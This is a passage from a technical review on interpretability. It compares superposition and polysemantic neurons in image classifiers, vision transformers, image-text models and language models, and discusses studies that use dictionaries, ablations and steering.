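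The exact methods require too much computation for large models. A dictionary with ten million entries has a hundred trillion possible connections, and testing them all would require measuring the loss that many times. A graph for one prompt avoids most of this problem by including only active features, and Olah and colleagues say this was a main reason for developing such graphs. They call the note on interference weights very preliminary, and its experiments use only toy networks. Still, they suspect interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding the connections across a whole model, rather than those behind one answer at a time.

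### Training models with fewer connections

Researchers can train a model to be easier to analyze instead of trying to untangle a finished one. Miller and colleagues' orthogonality penalty is a mild version of this approach. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI went much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers from scratch on code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections.

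A neuron with few connections can't easily take part in many unrelated computations, so limiting connections discourages superposition but doesn't prevent it. To find the part of the network responsible for a task, Gao and colleagues removed as many neurons and other components as they could while keeping performance on that task, replacing each with its average value. One task was to close a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. The network used one neuron to detect a quotation mark and another to tell single marks from double ones, and an attention head then copied the type to the end of the text. They confirmed by ablation that this small circuit was enough for the task and that the network needed it.

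These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text about equally well. This makes causal tests much cleaner, because a researcher can ablate a component and follow its few connections by hand. However, the tasks were simple and hand-picked, so they provide little evidence about how the networks handle rarer or more complicated concepts.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models with the same ability. Making the weights sparser improved the circuits but made the models less capable. Larger models improved this tradeoff, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one so that changing the sparse model's components would produce matching changes in the ordinary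 model. Those results are preliminary, and as with a dictionary, the part that is easy to edit may not correspond to anything the ordinary model uses.

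## Neurons in image classifiers compared with neurons in language models

Binkyte and colleagues say that superposition affects vision models less than language models, but they give no evidence. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which they cite for language models, compares the two kinds of model, but only by their neurons. In it, Elhage and colleagues write that many neurons in the early layers of the image classifier InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet) clearly correspond to single features, while such neurons seem rare in large language models. They add that the share of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 grows with depth.

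For the early layers, they cite detailed studies of particular neurons. They describe the trend with depth as an empirical finding but give no figures for it. Their remarks about language models are impressions from models they had studied. For example, they write that it is "our experience" that neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic.

### Curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which computes the same weighted sums over a small patch at every position in an image. Each set of weights produces a map of values, one per position, and researchers usually treat this map as a single neuron. A neuron that detects curves can therefore detect them anywhere in the image.

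In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI argued that people can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between its neurons. This is much easier if the neurons have clear meanings, so the group examined some of them closely. The best-known examples are neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to curves at a particular orientation. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues conclude that these neurons are not polysemantic. They tested the neurons with artificial images of curves and also sorted ordinary images by how strongly they activated each neuron. The images that activated a neuron weakly contained things such as edges and angles, which partly match a curve, so any second function would have to be rare. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), they built curve neurons by hand, and these responded much like the natural ones across a range of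 sizes and orientations.

This is unusually strong evidence that a neuron has one meaning, because it covers weak activations as well as strong ones, but it applies to only a handful of neurons. In 2020 the group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and about 80% of the neurons in the early layers.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows polysemantic neurons in both kinds of model. One neuron near the end of InceptionV1 responded to dog noses and metal poles. One in GPT-2 Medium responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions. Any difference between vision and language models must therefore be in how common such neurons are.

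### Rotating the axes of AlexNet

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, developed an automatic way to count neurons that match concepts. They collected images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, textures and colours, and most of the labels marked individual pixels. For each neuron, they found the regions of the images that produced its strongest 0.5% of activations. They then compared these regions with those for each concept:

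score = area in both / area in at least one

They called the neuron a detector for the concept if the score was above 0.04. This is a fairly loose standard. If the neuron's regions and the concept's regions had the same total area, only about 8% of the neuron's area would have to contain the concept. Changing the threshold changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also counted each neuron only for its best match, so the method doesn't show whether a neuron matches only one concept. A neuron that responded to both lamps and bicycles could still count as a lamp detector.

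Their main experiment used the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. When they rotated the layer's axes at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. It should have stayed about the same if most directions in the layer represented recognisable concepts. Smaller rotations had smaller effects. The rotation destroyed no information, since the next step can reverse it. A longer paper on the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also concludes that neurons are much more interpretable than one would expect from an arbitrary set of axes.

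To check the automatic labels, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers 15 images with the regions that activated a neuron most strongly, and asked whether a phrase described most of those regions. The table gives the share of neurons for which the workers agreed with a description that people had written in an earlier study.

| AlexNet layer | Neurons | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 59% |
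| 2 | 256 | 49% |
| 3 | 384 | 64% |
| 4 | 384 | 67% |
| 5 | 256 | 76% |

The share of interpretable neurons mostly rises with depth, whereas we would expect it to fall if polysemantic neurons became more common in deeper layers here too. But people also agreed most often about the last layer, probably because objects are easier to name than the textures and shapes that early neurons detect. The increase may therefore reflect human vocabulary more than the number of features each neuron represents.

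### Larger and newer vision models

A larger network could give more features their own neurons, which might make its neurons easier to understand. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this idea on 767 neurons from nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt (89 million). Participants saw nine images that activated a neuron strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which about 76,000 passed the quality checks.

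When the example images were real photographs, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. Since guessing gives 50%, this is equivalent to knowing the answer 60% of the time and guessing otherwise. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. For most models, a layer's depth had no substantial link to its score.

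These scores came from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were those that activated the neuron most and least in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the models with less extreme images, scores fell sharply, even for images from around the top and bottom 1% of activations. Participants had apparently learned what activates a neuron most strongly but little about its ordinary behaviour.

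In *CoE*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write three short descriptions of each of the 15 image patches that best represented each neuron in ResNet-152. After they merged descriptions with the same meaning, an average of 13 remained per neuron. This number probably exaggerates how polysemantic the neurons are, because a neuron that detects sharks can receive the descriptions "shark", "water" and "blue" from the same pictures. They also scored neurons by how evenly the descriptions were spread, and people agreed with the score on 75% of 300 pairs of neurons. By this score, neurons in the third of the network's four stages were the most polysemantic, and those in the first and last stages were less so. Like the AlexNet ratings and the results of Zimmermann and colleagues, this does not fit a steady increase in polysemanticity with depth.

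### Ratings of language-model neurons

In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) rated 60 random MLP neurons from each of five ordinary transformers with 1 to 64 layers. Three of the researchers spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. About 35% of the neurons passed. The strictest rater accepted about 20%, and the other two about 40%.

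A few months later, much the same group described clean neurons in language models as rare. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the raters had mainly judged strong activations. In a note added after publication, the researchers say they have become more pessimistic about the measure because a neuron that looks clean when strongly active may respond to other things when weakly active.

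We can't compare the 35% directly with the 49% to 76% for AlexNet, because the AlexNet raters only had to judge a description that somebody else had written, whereas the language-model raters had to think of one themselves. The 80% from Zimmermann and colleagues is a share of correct answers, not of interpretable neurons. None of these studies gave the same test to both kinds of model, so we can't tell from their figures whether the two kinds differ, or by how much.

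Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used interventions instead of ratings. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are" and "The parent is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones and replaced the others with their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb, and ablating those neurons removed almost all of it. They needed about the same number of sparse autoencoder features. On another task, they found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the answer by steering these neurons.

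Neurons in language models therefore seem more useful for causal analysis than their reputation suggests. However, the 200 neurons may also contribute to many other tasks, so the result does not show that each has a single meaning.

### Images as grids

Binkyte and colleagues attribute the supposed advantage of vision models to "structured data formats", which may refer to the regular grid of pixels in an image. A convolutional network can apply the same weights across this grid, so it does not have to store the same feature separately for each position. For example, eight neurons can detect curves in eight orientations anywhere on a 14-by-14 map. Without shared weights, the network would need 1,568 neurons, one for each orientation and position.

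But transformers do much the same with text. They apply the same MLP at every token, so they don't need a separate "in French" neuron for each position in a passage.

Bau and colleagues also compared versions of AlexNet trained on different tasks. Networks trained without human labels, for example by solving jigsaw puzzles made from images, had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors. All the networks processed grids of pixels, so the input format alone does not determine how well neurons match concepts. It also does not explain why InceptionV1 contains curve detectors as well as a neuron that responds to both dog noses and metal poles.

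The format could still help indirectly, because a small patch of an image usually contains a few common features, such as edges and textures, and a network may have less reason to make common features share neurons.

### Common edges and rare facts

In the toy experiments, networks shared dimensions between features that were rarely active. Edges and curves appear in nearly every photograph, while a language model benefits from representing facts about people whose names almost never appear in its data. Elhage and colleagues suggest that later layers of InceptionV1 might be more polysemantic because their features are rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge. They also suggest that the first MLP layer of a language model may have to distinguish the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans, each of which would be a rare feature.

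This explanation can account for opposite patterns in the two kinds of model. An image classifier builds rare features gradually from common ones, but a language model's input already contains rare combinations of tokens. The explanation fits the results of Gurnee and colleagues, who found signs of superposition mainly in early layers. It fits less well with the studies of vision models that found no steady increase in polysemantic neurons with depth.

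Zimmermann and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how often a neuron is active and how easy it is to interpret. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because a neuron's activity does not show how rare its features are. A neuron that responds to ten features, each present in 0.1% of images, is active about as often as one that responds to a single feature present in 1%. Researchers would need to know how common the features are to test the explanation properly.

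Some evidence suggests that vision networks can also run short of neurons. Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 neurons. The wider layer had detectors for many more concepts, although the network classified images no more accurately. Widening the layer further, to as many as 2,048 neurons, added few new concepts. This fits the idea that features compete for neurons in a narrow layer, but the number of concepts might also have levelled off because the network had no use for more of the labelled ones.

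Of the four explanations considered here, rarity has the most support from theory. The evidence from real vision models is indirect and mixed.

### Special axes

Like the MLP layers in a language model, a convolutional network usually applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such function to align features with its coordinates. Comparing convolutional neurons with residual stream coordinates would therefore make vision models look easier to interpret, even if both models stored the same number of features with the same overlaps.

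In an earlier experiment, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that annotators saw patterns along random directions in BERT's output about as often as along its coordinates. In another, rotating AlexNet's axes removed 80% of its detectable concepts. These results do not establish that vision models organise concepts much more neatly, because BERT's output coordinates are not neurons. A fair comparison would use MLP neurons. If MLP neurons are more polysemantic than convolutional neurons, these experiments do not explain why.

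Within one language model, Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times fewer components for the verb task when they used MLP neurons than when they used the coordinates of the MLP's output. They suggest this is because only the neurons have special axes. An MLP also usually has several times as many neurons as output coordinates, which may have contributed to the difference.

Training methods can also weaken the alignment between features and neurons. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, reduced the number of concept detectors in AlexNet. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets training rotate the axes more easily. Results for InceptionV1 may therefore depend on the version, because the original did not use batch normalisation but the one Black and colleagues studied did.

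### Fixed classes and open-ended text

An ordinary ImageNet classifier assigns each image to one of 1,000 classes, while a language model may have to continue any kind of text. The last stage of ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels, so each class could have a direction perpendicular to all the others. A language model has far more output tokens than dimensions, so the tokens' directions cannot all be perpendicular. The comparison is less clear in earlier layers, where a classifier may use far more features than it has classes.

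The training task also affects which concepts individual neurons match. Bau and colleagues found more detectors in networks trained to recognise scenes than in those trained to recognise ImageNet's objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising many objects. A network that learned to colour greyscale images had almost no colour detectors.

If a fixed set of classes made neurons easier to understand, neurons should be harder to understand in a vision model trained on a more open-ended task. Zimmermann and colleagues tested one such model, a ResNet-50 trained to match 400 million images with their captions. Its neurons scored about the same as those of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's classes. This counts against the class-based explanation in convolutional networks, though only for strong activations.

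### Clean neurons and overlapping features

All these studies of vision models measure how well individual neurons match concepts. A neuron that closely matches one concept is evidence that a feature lies along that neuron's axis, but superposition depends on whether feature directions overlap.

The AlexNet experiment separates these two properties. If u and v are feature directions and Q is the rotation, then

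(Qu)·(Qv) = u·v

The rotation therefore doesn't change the overlap between any pair of features, or the interference in any tied readout that rotates with them. But the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so we cannot use the number of detectors to measure how much features overlap.

A layer can also store most of its features in superposition even if most of its neurons are clean. Suppose 90 of a layer's 100 neurons each represent one common feature, while the other ten share 100 rare features. Then 90% of the neurons are clean, but 100 of the 190 features, or 53%, are in superposition.

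Rare features could also be spread thinly over neurons that look clean. For example, a feature with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 on each of 100 neurons has a direction of length one and overlaps by only 0.1 or −0.1 with each neuron's main feature. As in the toy networks, each neuron's strongest activations would still come almost entirely from its main feature, so raters who saw only those activations would call all 100 neurons clean.

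Softmax linear units may have had an effect like this. Elhage and colleagues designed this activation function to make large activations suppress small ones. It turns the activations (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0) and leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged, but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size. The function therefore shrinks a feature less when it is on one neuron than when it is spread over many.

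On its own, this function made models perform like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. The researchers restored the performance by rescaling the activations afterwards. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of neurons then passed the quick test for interpretability, compared with about 35% in ordinary models. At 64 layers the gap was much smaller, 42% against 33%. The researchers suspect that the rescaling let the models recover features spread over many small activations. If so, some features would have become harder to find even though more neurons passed the test.

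Polysemantic neurons are also weak evidence of overlap, since they can arise when features don't overlap but are rotated relative to the neurons. Black and colleagues searched for other directions in GPT-2 Small and InceptionV1 with a method that approximates activations as sums of a few directions with non-negative weights. Most of the directions they found seemed to have a single meaning, even in layers with highly polysemantic neurons. They used only 64 directions in GPT-2 Small, too few to show whether a full set of the model's features would overlap.

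Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each feature corresponds to one neuron. Their participants did better than chance, so the assumption is at least partly useful, but they note that this does not rule out other ways of storing features.

Features that line up with neurons are easier to find and change in causal analysis. A researcher who wants to remove curves from InceptionV1 can ablate the curve neurons without first searching for a direction. But the edit's side effects depend on how much other features overlap with those neurons. If rare features are spread over 100 neurons, as in the example above, steering one clean neuron by one unit changes the tied reading of every rare feature by 0.1, up or down. To find out whether this problem is smaller in vision models, researchers would have to measure the overlaps between feature directions, or the off-target effects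 of matched interventions, in both kinds of model.

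## Overlap between concepts in vision transformers and image-text models

Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Like language models, they pass information through a residual stream of fixed width, whose coordinates have no special status. We can therefore infer little from the clean curve neurons of InceptionV1 about how much concepts overlap in a vision transformer. Researchers have searched these models for directions rather than individual neurons, mostly with the same sparse autoencoders they use on language models.

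### Circuits in the residual stream

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, trained autoencoders on each layer of three vision transformers. One was trained to classify labelled images, another, DINOv2, was trained on images alone, and the third was the image encoder of CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions. The researchers kept only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. One entry they discuss is number 2,729 in its layer, so that layer's dictionary has at least 3.5 times as many entries as the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

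The researchers labelled about 6,600 dictionary entries by hand. In blind ratings, they and 16 non-experts found the entries easier to interpret than "neurons" at every layer. These neurons appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so the ratings show that the dictionary provides more interpretable axes, but not that features outnumber dimensions.

Some dictionary entries resemble neurons in InceptionV1. In an early layer of the classifier, a family of entries together detects curves at every angle. The classifier builds these curve detectors from line detectors, and the line detectors from colour contrasts, as InceptionV1 does. Both networks seem to compute the same features, but researchers can find them on single neurons in InceptionV1 and need a dictionary to find them in the classifier.

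The patch grid may create extra features, so the regular format of an image doesn't guarantee that a model needs fewer of them. One entry in the first layer detects L-shaped corners only when they line up with the grid, so the model would need other features to recognise a corner split across patches. A convolutional network largely avoids this problem by applying the same weights at closely spaced positions.

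To find a circuit for one image, Kim and colleagues started from the model's score for the correct class minus its average score for all classes. They used gradients to estimate how much each entry in the last layer affected this difference, and kept the most important ones. They then moved back one layer at a time, keeping the entries that most affected those already in the circuit. Faithfulness measures how much of the score the circuit preserves:

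faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the score with only the circuit, m(G) the score with everything, and m(∅) the score with nothing. The table shows faithfulness averaged over a range of circuit sizes, for 1,500 images.

| Parts of the circuit | Classifier | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random coordinates | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected coordinates | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
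| Random dictionary entries | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected dictionary entries | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The selected entries do far better than the selected coordinates, but this difference may not be specific to vision. Coordinates without special axes also did badly in Arora and colleagues' experiments on a language model. The circuits can also include error terms for whatever the dictionary misses, so a high score doesn't mean named features explain everything.

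Kim and colleagues also ablated the entries at one layer of a circuit and measured how much its later entries fell. These fell by about 54% on average, compared with 31 to 36% in circuits made of random entries. Removing almost any group of entries therefore disturbs many later ones, so a fall in a later entry is weak evidence of a specific connection unless it clearly exceeds the random baseline.

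The researchers then used the circuits to reduce the classifier's reliance on misleading features. For example, many freight cars in ImageNet have graffiti on them, so the classifier treats graffiti as evidence of a freight car. For each of seven classes, they used the circuit for a single image to look for a feature like this, and ablated the entry responsible. They then measured how well the class score separated images of the real object from images with only the misleading feature, where 1 means perfect separation. The measure rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%.

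Average accuracy across all 1,000 classes is a useful check for off-target effects, but it can hide severe damage to a few classes. If the classes are equally common, a model that lost the ability to recognise one class and kept its accuracy on the other 999 would see its average fall by about 0.1 percentage points.

Researchers have also removed misleading cues from language models. Shi and colleagues describe work by Marks and colleagues on a classifier that predicted people's professions from text. In its training data, gender predicted the answer perfectly. Ablating 55 dictionary entries in Pythia-70M raised accuracy for the worst-affected group from 24.4% to 76.0%, while ablating 55 random entries had no effect. The text and image experiments used different measures of success, so they don't show which kind of model is easier to edit.

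Kim and colleagues find vision models harder to interpret than language models. Many visual features have no concise name, an image has hundreds of tokens, and there are few ready-made tasks like matching a verb with its subject. They also describe vision transformers as more polysemantic than convolutional networks, citing other work that includes *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose vision examples come from convolutional networks.

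### The arrangement of concepts in DINOv2

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a much larger dictionary on DINOv2, with 32,000 entries for 768 dimensions. With only eight entries active per token, the dictionary explained more than 88% of the variance. To make the results more repeatable, they required each entry's direction to be a mixture of real activations.

Most of the learned directions were nearly perpendicular, but large overlaps were more common than among random directions or in an arrangement that keeps the largest overlap as small as possible. The learned directions also used some dimensions much more heavily than others.

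Part of this overlap seems to be meaningful. Pairs that pointed in opposite directions were often opposite ends of a single feature, so steering towards one end should lower the reading of the other. The 100 entries most useful for a task, such as estimating depth, also overlapped more with one another than randomly chosen entries did. Editing one depth cue may therefore be especially likely to disturb others. However, entries that were active together were only slightly more likely to have similar directions.

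The size of these overlaps may partly reflect the method. Activations from similar patches lie close together, so requiring the directions to be mixtures of activations could bring the directions closer together too. A different kind of autoencoder might find less overlap in the same model.

Fel and colleagues also found three entries that represented position and were active on a very large share of tokens. Unlike sparse features, they can interfere on almost every input, although all three were weak.

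These findings led Fel and colleagues to question whether concepts are directions. An attention head outputs a weighted average of a set of vectors, using positive weights that add up to one, so its output always lies within the region those vectors enclose. The outputs of several heads then add together. Fel and colleagues propose that each activation is a sum of such averages, and that a concept is a landmark or a region rather than a direction. The activation for part of a rabbit might combine a mixture of animals, a mixture of positions and a mixture of distances.

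Fel and colleagues present this idea as a working hypothesis. Their preliminary evidence is that about ten landmarks per image reconstructed the image's tokens at least as well as a sparse autoencoder did. If the hypothesis is right, steering towards a concept should work only until the activation reaches the landmark, and pushing further would produce an unnatural activation. Attention heads in language models also compute weighted averages, so the argument gives no reason to expect vision and language models to differ.

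### The search for superposition in CLIP

Image-text models often confuse which colour belongs to which shape. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) suspected that superposition in CLIP's image encoder caused this. When they gave CLIP the phrase "a green square" and a picture of a red square and a green circle, a heatmap of the regions that influenced its score highlighted both objects.

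The researchers made 500 simple images with up to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. They recorded 24,576 values from the encoder, 1,024 at the output of the MLP in each of its 24 layers. For each value, they found the 30 images that raised it most and counted how often each of the 16 properties appeared. One of the more selective values responded to circles and squares as well as to pink and red. The researchers say that results like this prove that superposition is present.

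That conclusion is too strong. The values come from the MLP's final linear layer, whose individual coordinates have no special role, so the mixed responses could arise because the properties lie along directions rotated from the coordinate axes. Sixteen properties would also fit in 1,024 dimensions without overlapping.

The researchers also tested whether superposition predicts confusion between properties. For each pair, they added up how strongly the 1,000 most selective coordinates responded to both properties. Pairs with higher totals lay closer together in CLIP's output and were easier to confuse, though the researchers call the correlation weak. The total doesn't show whether the properties share coordinates, because it is 4 both when two coordinates respond only to red and two only to squares, and when all four respond half to red and half to squares.

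### Overlap and errors in image-text models

In many current image-text models, an encoder converts the image into vectors in the same space as the word tokens, and a language model processes both together. Visual and textual features therefore share one residual stream, so the distinction Binkyte and colleagues drew between vision and language models partly disappears.

Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, studied this shared space in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B. For each concept, they averaged the image tokens that showed it, subtracted the average over all concepts, and rescaled the result to length one. To replace concept A with concept B, they changed every image token as follows:

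h′ = h − (h·v_A)v_A + (h·v_A)v_B

The colour vectors came from artificial pictures of single shapes, but they also worked on photographs. In one example, replacing the red vector with the blue one made Qwen describe a red rose as blue. Across 60 photographs and 300 replacements, the new colour appeared in 85% of Qwen's answers, 88% of InternVL's and 96% of Gemma's.

When the researchers used directions learned by probes instead, the success rates were 4%, 61% and 4%. The researchers suggest that the probes had learned shortcuts, which separate the training examples but don't match how the model represents colour. This fits the earlier distinction between storage and readout directions.

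A harder test used 36 combinations of colour and shape, such as "red square". The model had to report the new object, stop reporting the old one and leave a third object unchanged. The success rates were 78% for Qwen, 36% for InternVL and 75% for Gemma. Unlike most steering experiments, this one counts an off-target effect as a failure, although it checks only one other object.

The formula shows how overlap can spoil such an edit. After the replacement, the reading of A is (h·v_A)(v_A·v_B), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. The reading of a third concept, C, changes by

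(h·v_A)(v_B·v_C − v_A·v_C)

A third object is therefore safe if it overlaps equally with the old and new ones. If we replace a red square with a blue triangle, a red circle is at risk because it overlaps more with the old object than with the new one.

Savietto and colleagues then tested whether overlap is associated with ordinary mistakes. They showed the models pictures of 2 to 40 coloured shapes and asked whether a particular object, such as a purple heart, was present. For each picture, they found the largest cosine similarity between the vector for that object and the vector for any other object shown. They grouped the pictures by this similarity and calculated the models' accuracy on each group.

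| Correlation between similarity and accuracy | Qwen | InternVL | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object present | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 |
| Object absent | −0.83 | −0.88 | −0.69 |

Greater overlap was correlated with more missed objects when the target was present and more false reports when it was absent. The correlations are very strong, but grouping the pictures removes much of the variation between individual answers. The largest similarity also tends to rise with the number of objects, and crowded pictures may be harder for other reasons. Similar appearance could cause both the overlap and the mistakes, since a purple star looks more like a purple heart than a green square does.

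A second experiment gives better evidence that the model's geometry matters. The researchers gave each model several labelled colours and had it choose the one closest to a target. They predicted the model's confidence from how clearly its chosen colour stood out from the others, measured by position on a standard colour wheel or by similarity between concept vectors. The correlation with confidence was 0.60 to 0.66 for the colour wheel and 0.78 to 0.84 for the vectors. The two measures were about equally good at predicting which colour the model would choose.

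### Shared structure and lack of room

The vectors for colour and shape suggest that these overlaps may arise because objects share properties, rather than because the models have too little room. Objects that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than objects that shared neither, and it made little difference which colour or shape they shared. We would expect this if the vector for a red square were the sum of a vector for red and a vector for square.

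Suppose six colour vectors of length one are evenly spaced around their average, which takes five dimensions, and six shape vectors are arranged the same way in another five. The dot product between any two colours, or any two shapes, is then −⅕. If each combination's vector is the sum of its colour and shape vectors, a red square and a red circle have a cosine similarity of (1 − ⅕)/2 = 0.4, while a red square and a blue circle have one of −0.2. So 36 combinations can overlap considerably while occupying only 10 of the more than 3,500 dimensions in the model.

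As with the days of the week, whether this is superposition depends on how we count features. If each of the 36 combinations is a feature, they share ten dimensions, but if the features are six colours and six shapes, colour does not interfere with shape.

Representing a coloured shape as the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector also creates a problem that extra dimensions would not solve. The vectors for a red square and a blue circle have the same total as those for a blue square and a red circle, so a later step that adds up the vectors across the whole image can't tell the two scenes apart. To do so, the model would need separate features for the combinations, or would have to keep track of where each property occurs.

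Researchers can test the effect of limited capacity by controlling a network's width. Stevinson and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), using synthetic networks and small vision transformers with a deliberately narrow layer. Shi and colleagues widened a network on a synthetic task until every class could have its own perpendicular direction, which they consider the strongest control. These experiments are evidence that image models share directions when capacity is short. They don't show how short of capacity a full-sized image model is, because the researchers created the shortage.

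### Adding and removing visual concepts

In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) compared more kinds of concept in six image-text models. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, and averaged the difference in activation at the last token. They then added this average difference to the residual stream while the model processed another image. The table shows how often the model mentioned the concept when they intervened at the most effective layer, averaged over the six models.

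| Kind of concept | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Happiness | 75% |
| Physical object | Cat | 59% |
| Visual style | Cartoon | 26% |
| Abstract concept | Justice | 25% |

Adding an object's vector worked at only a few layers, while the effects of abstract concepts were spread over more layers. Deng and colleagues conclude that models store objects locally and distribute abstract concepts across the network. The image pairs may explain part of the difference. Many of the object pairs came from datasets of edited images, where the two pictures are otherwise much alike. Two photographs that differ only in whether they show justice are much harder to find, so the vector for an abstract concept may include more unrelated features.

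The main success rate counts only the intended effect, so an output that mentioned a cat but left out the rest of the picture would still count as a success. With vectors five times as strong, the success rate collapsed in the last layers because the model could no longer produce coherent text.

Side effects also occur in models that generate images. Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which Cassano and colleagues used autoencoders to remove concepts from two such models. Depending on the autoencoder, between 43% and 61% of the generated images had visible defects, compared with 1 or 2% without the intervention. Between 45% and 100% of the edited activations had lengths outside their normal range. The autoencoders were better at locating a concept than at removing it. When Cassano and colleagues used one only to find the relevant patches, which they then replaced, the share of images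 with defects fell from 57% to 16%.

### Checking an internal edit against an edited image

Images may have a practical advantage for causal analysis, because a researcher can remove or alter part of a picture and see which activations change. Fel and colleagues used this approach to understand entries that were active everywhere except on a particular object. Judging only by where they were active, these entries looked like background detectors, but they switched off when the researchers removed the object and left the background in place. The entries therefore seem to represent something like "the object is elsewhere in this image".

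The same researchers used filters to study depth. One filter removed shadows, another smoothed textures but kept edges, and a third emphasised fine detail such as converging lines. Some entries responded mainly to one of these cues, while others responded to several.

Text also allows small, controlled changes, such as replacing "he" with "she", and researchers can build thousands of matched sentences from templates. But the available words limit which changes are possible, and replacing "Paris" with "Rome" changes many facts at once. Researchers can change an image more gradually, for example by making an object slightly smaller or bluer. They can also mask an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture as a control.

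However, editing an image, like editing text, rarely changes just one feature. A grey mask introduces an unnatural shape, and a filter that removes shadows may also remove texture. Removing a dog also removes its colour, outline and fur.

An edited input is most useful as a comparison for an internal intervention. To check the experiment with the red rose, one could recolour the rose blue in the photograph and record the model's activations. If steering changes only the colour, the readings of "rose", "garden" and "daylight" should be about the same as for the recoloured photograph. Differences would reveal off-target effects that asking the model about the flower's colour would not.

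Edits to the residual stream and edits to the image need to cover the same information. Deng and colleagues subtracted an object's vector from the residual stream while the object was still visible in the image. The model mentioned the object much less often, but an internal measure of support for its name rose to between 10⁶ and 10⁸. Values this large are hard to interpret, because a model with such strong support for one word would normally write it. The researchers suggest that the model was drawing on the image to replace the missing information. Removing the object from the image would also have removed this second source of information.

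Information is similarly hard to locate. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues note that attention mixes information between patches and vision transformers often use background patches to store information about the whole image. Masking a dog in the input therefore differs from ablating the activations at the dog's position in a later layer, and language models have the same problem.

Being able to edit inputs more easily would not show that a model's concepts overlap less. If removing a dog from a photograph changes the model's answer, the dog affected the answer, regardless of how the model represents dogs. Superposition becomes a problem when a researcher tries to attribute that effect to a particular direction in the model's activation space.

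### Conditions for a fair comparison

One could try to settle the question by comparing published dictionaries. The table compares Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 with the one Miller and colleagues used for the language model Gemma 2 2B. The last two rows give the lowest possible values for unit directions in the same number of dimensions, calculated with the limits introduced earlier. The calculation of typical interference also assumes that active features have strength 1 and that their errors have random signs.

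| | Gemma 2 2B | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 2,304 | 768 |
| Dictionary entries | 65,536 | 32,000 |
| Entries per dimension | 28 | 42 |
| Entries active per token | 20 | 8 |
| Sum of one entry's squared overlaps with the others | 27 | 41 |
| Typical interference in one reading | 0.09 | 0.10 |

DINOv2 looks more crowded, but the smaller number of active entries almost cancels this out. More importantly, researchers chose the size of both dictionaries and how many entries could be active, so the differences in the table reflect those choices as much as the models themselves.

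Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a measure that depends less directly on the size of the dictionary. They calculate each entry's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs, and from these shares the effective number of features:

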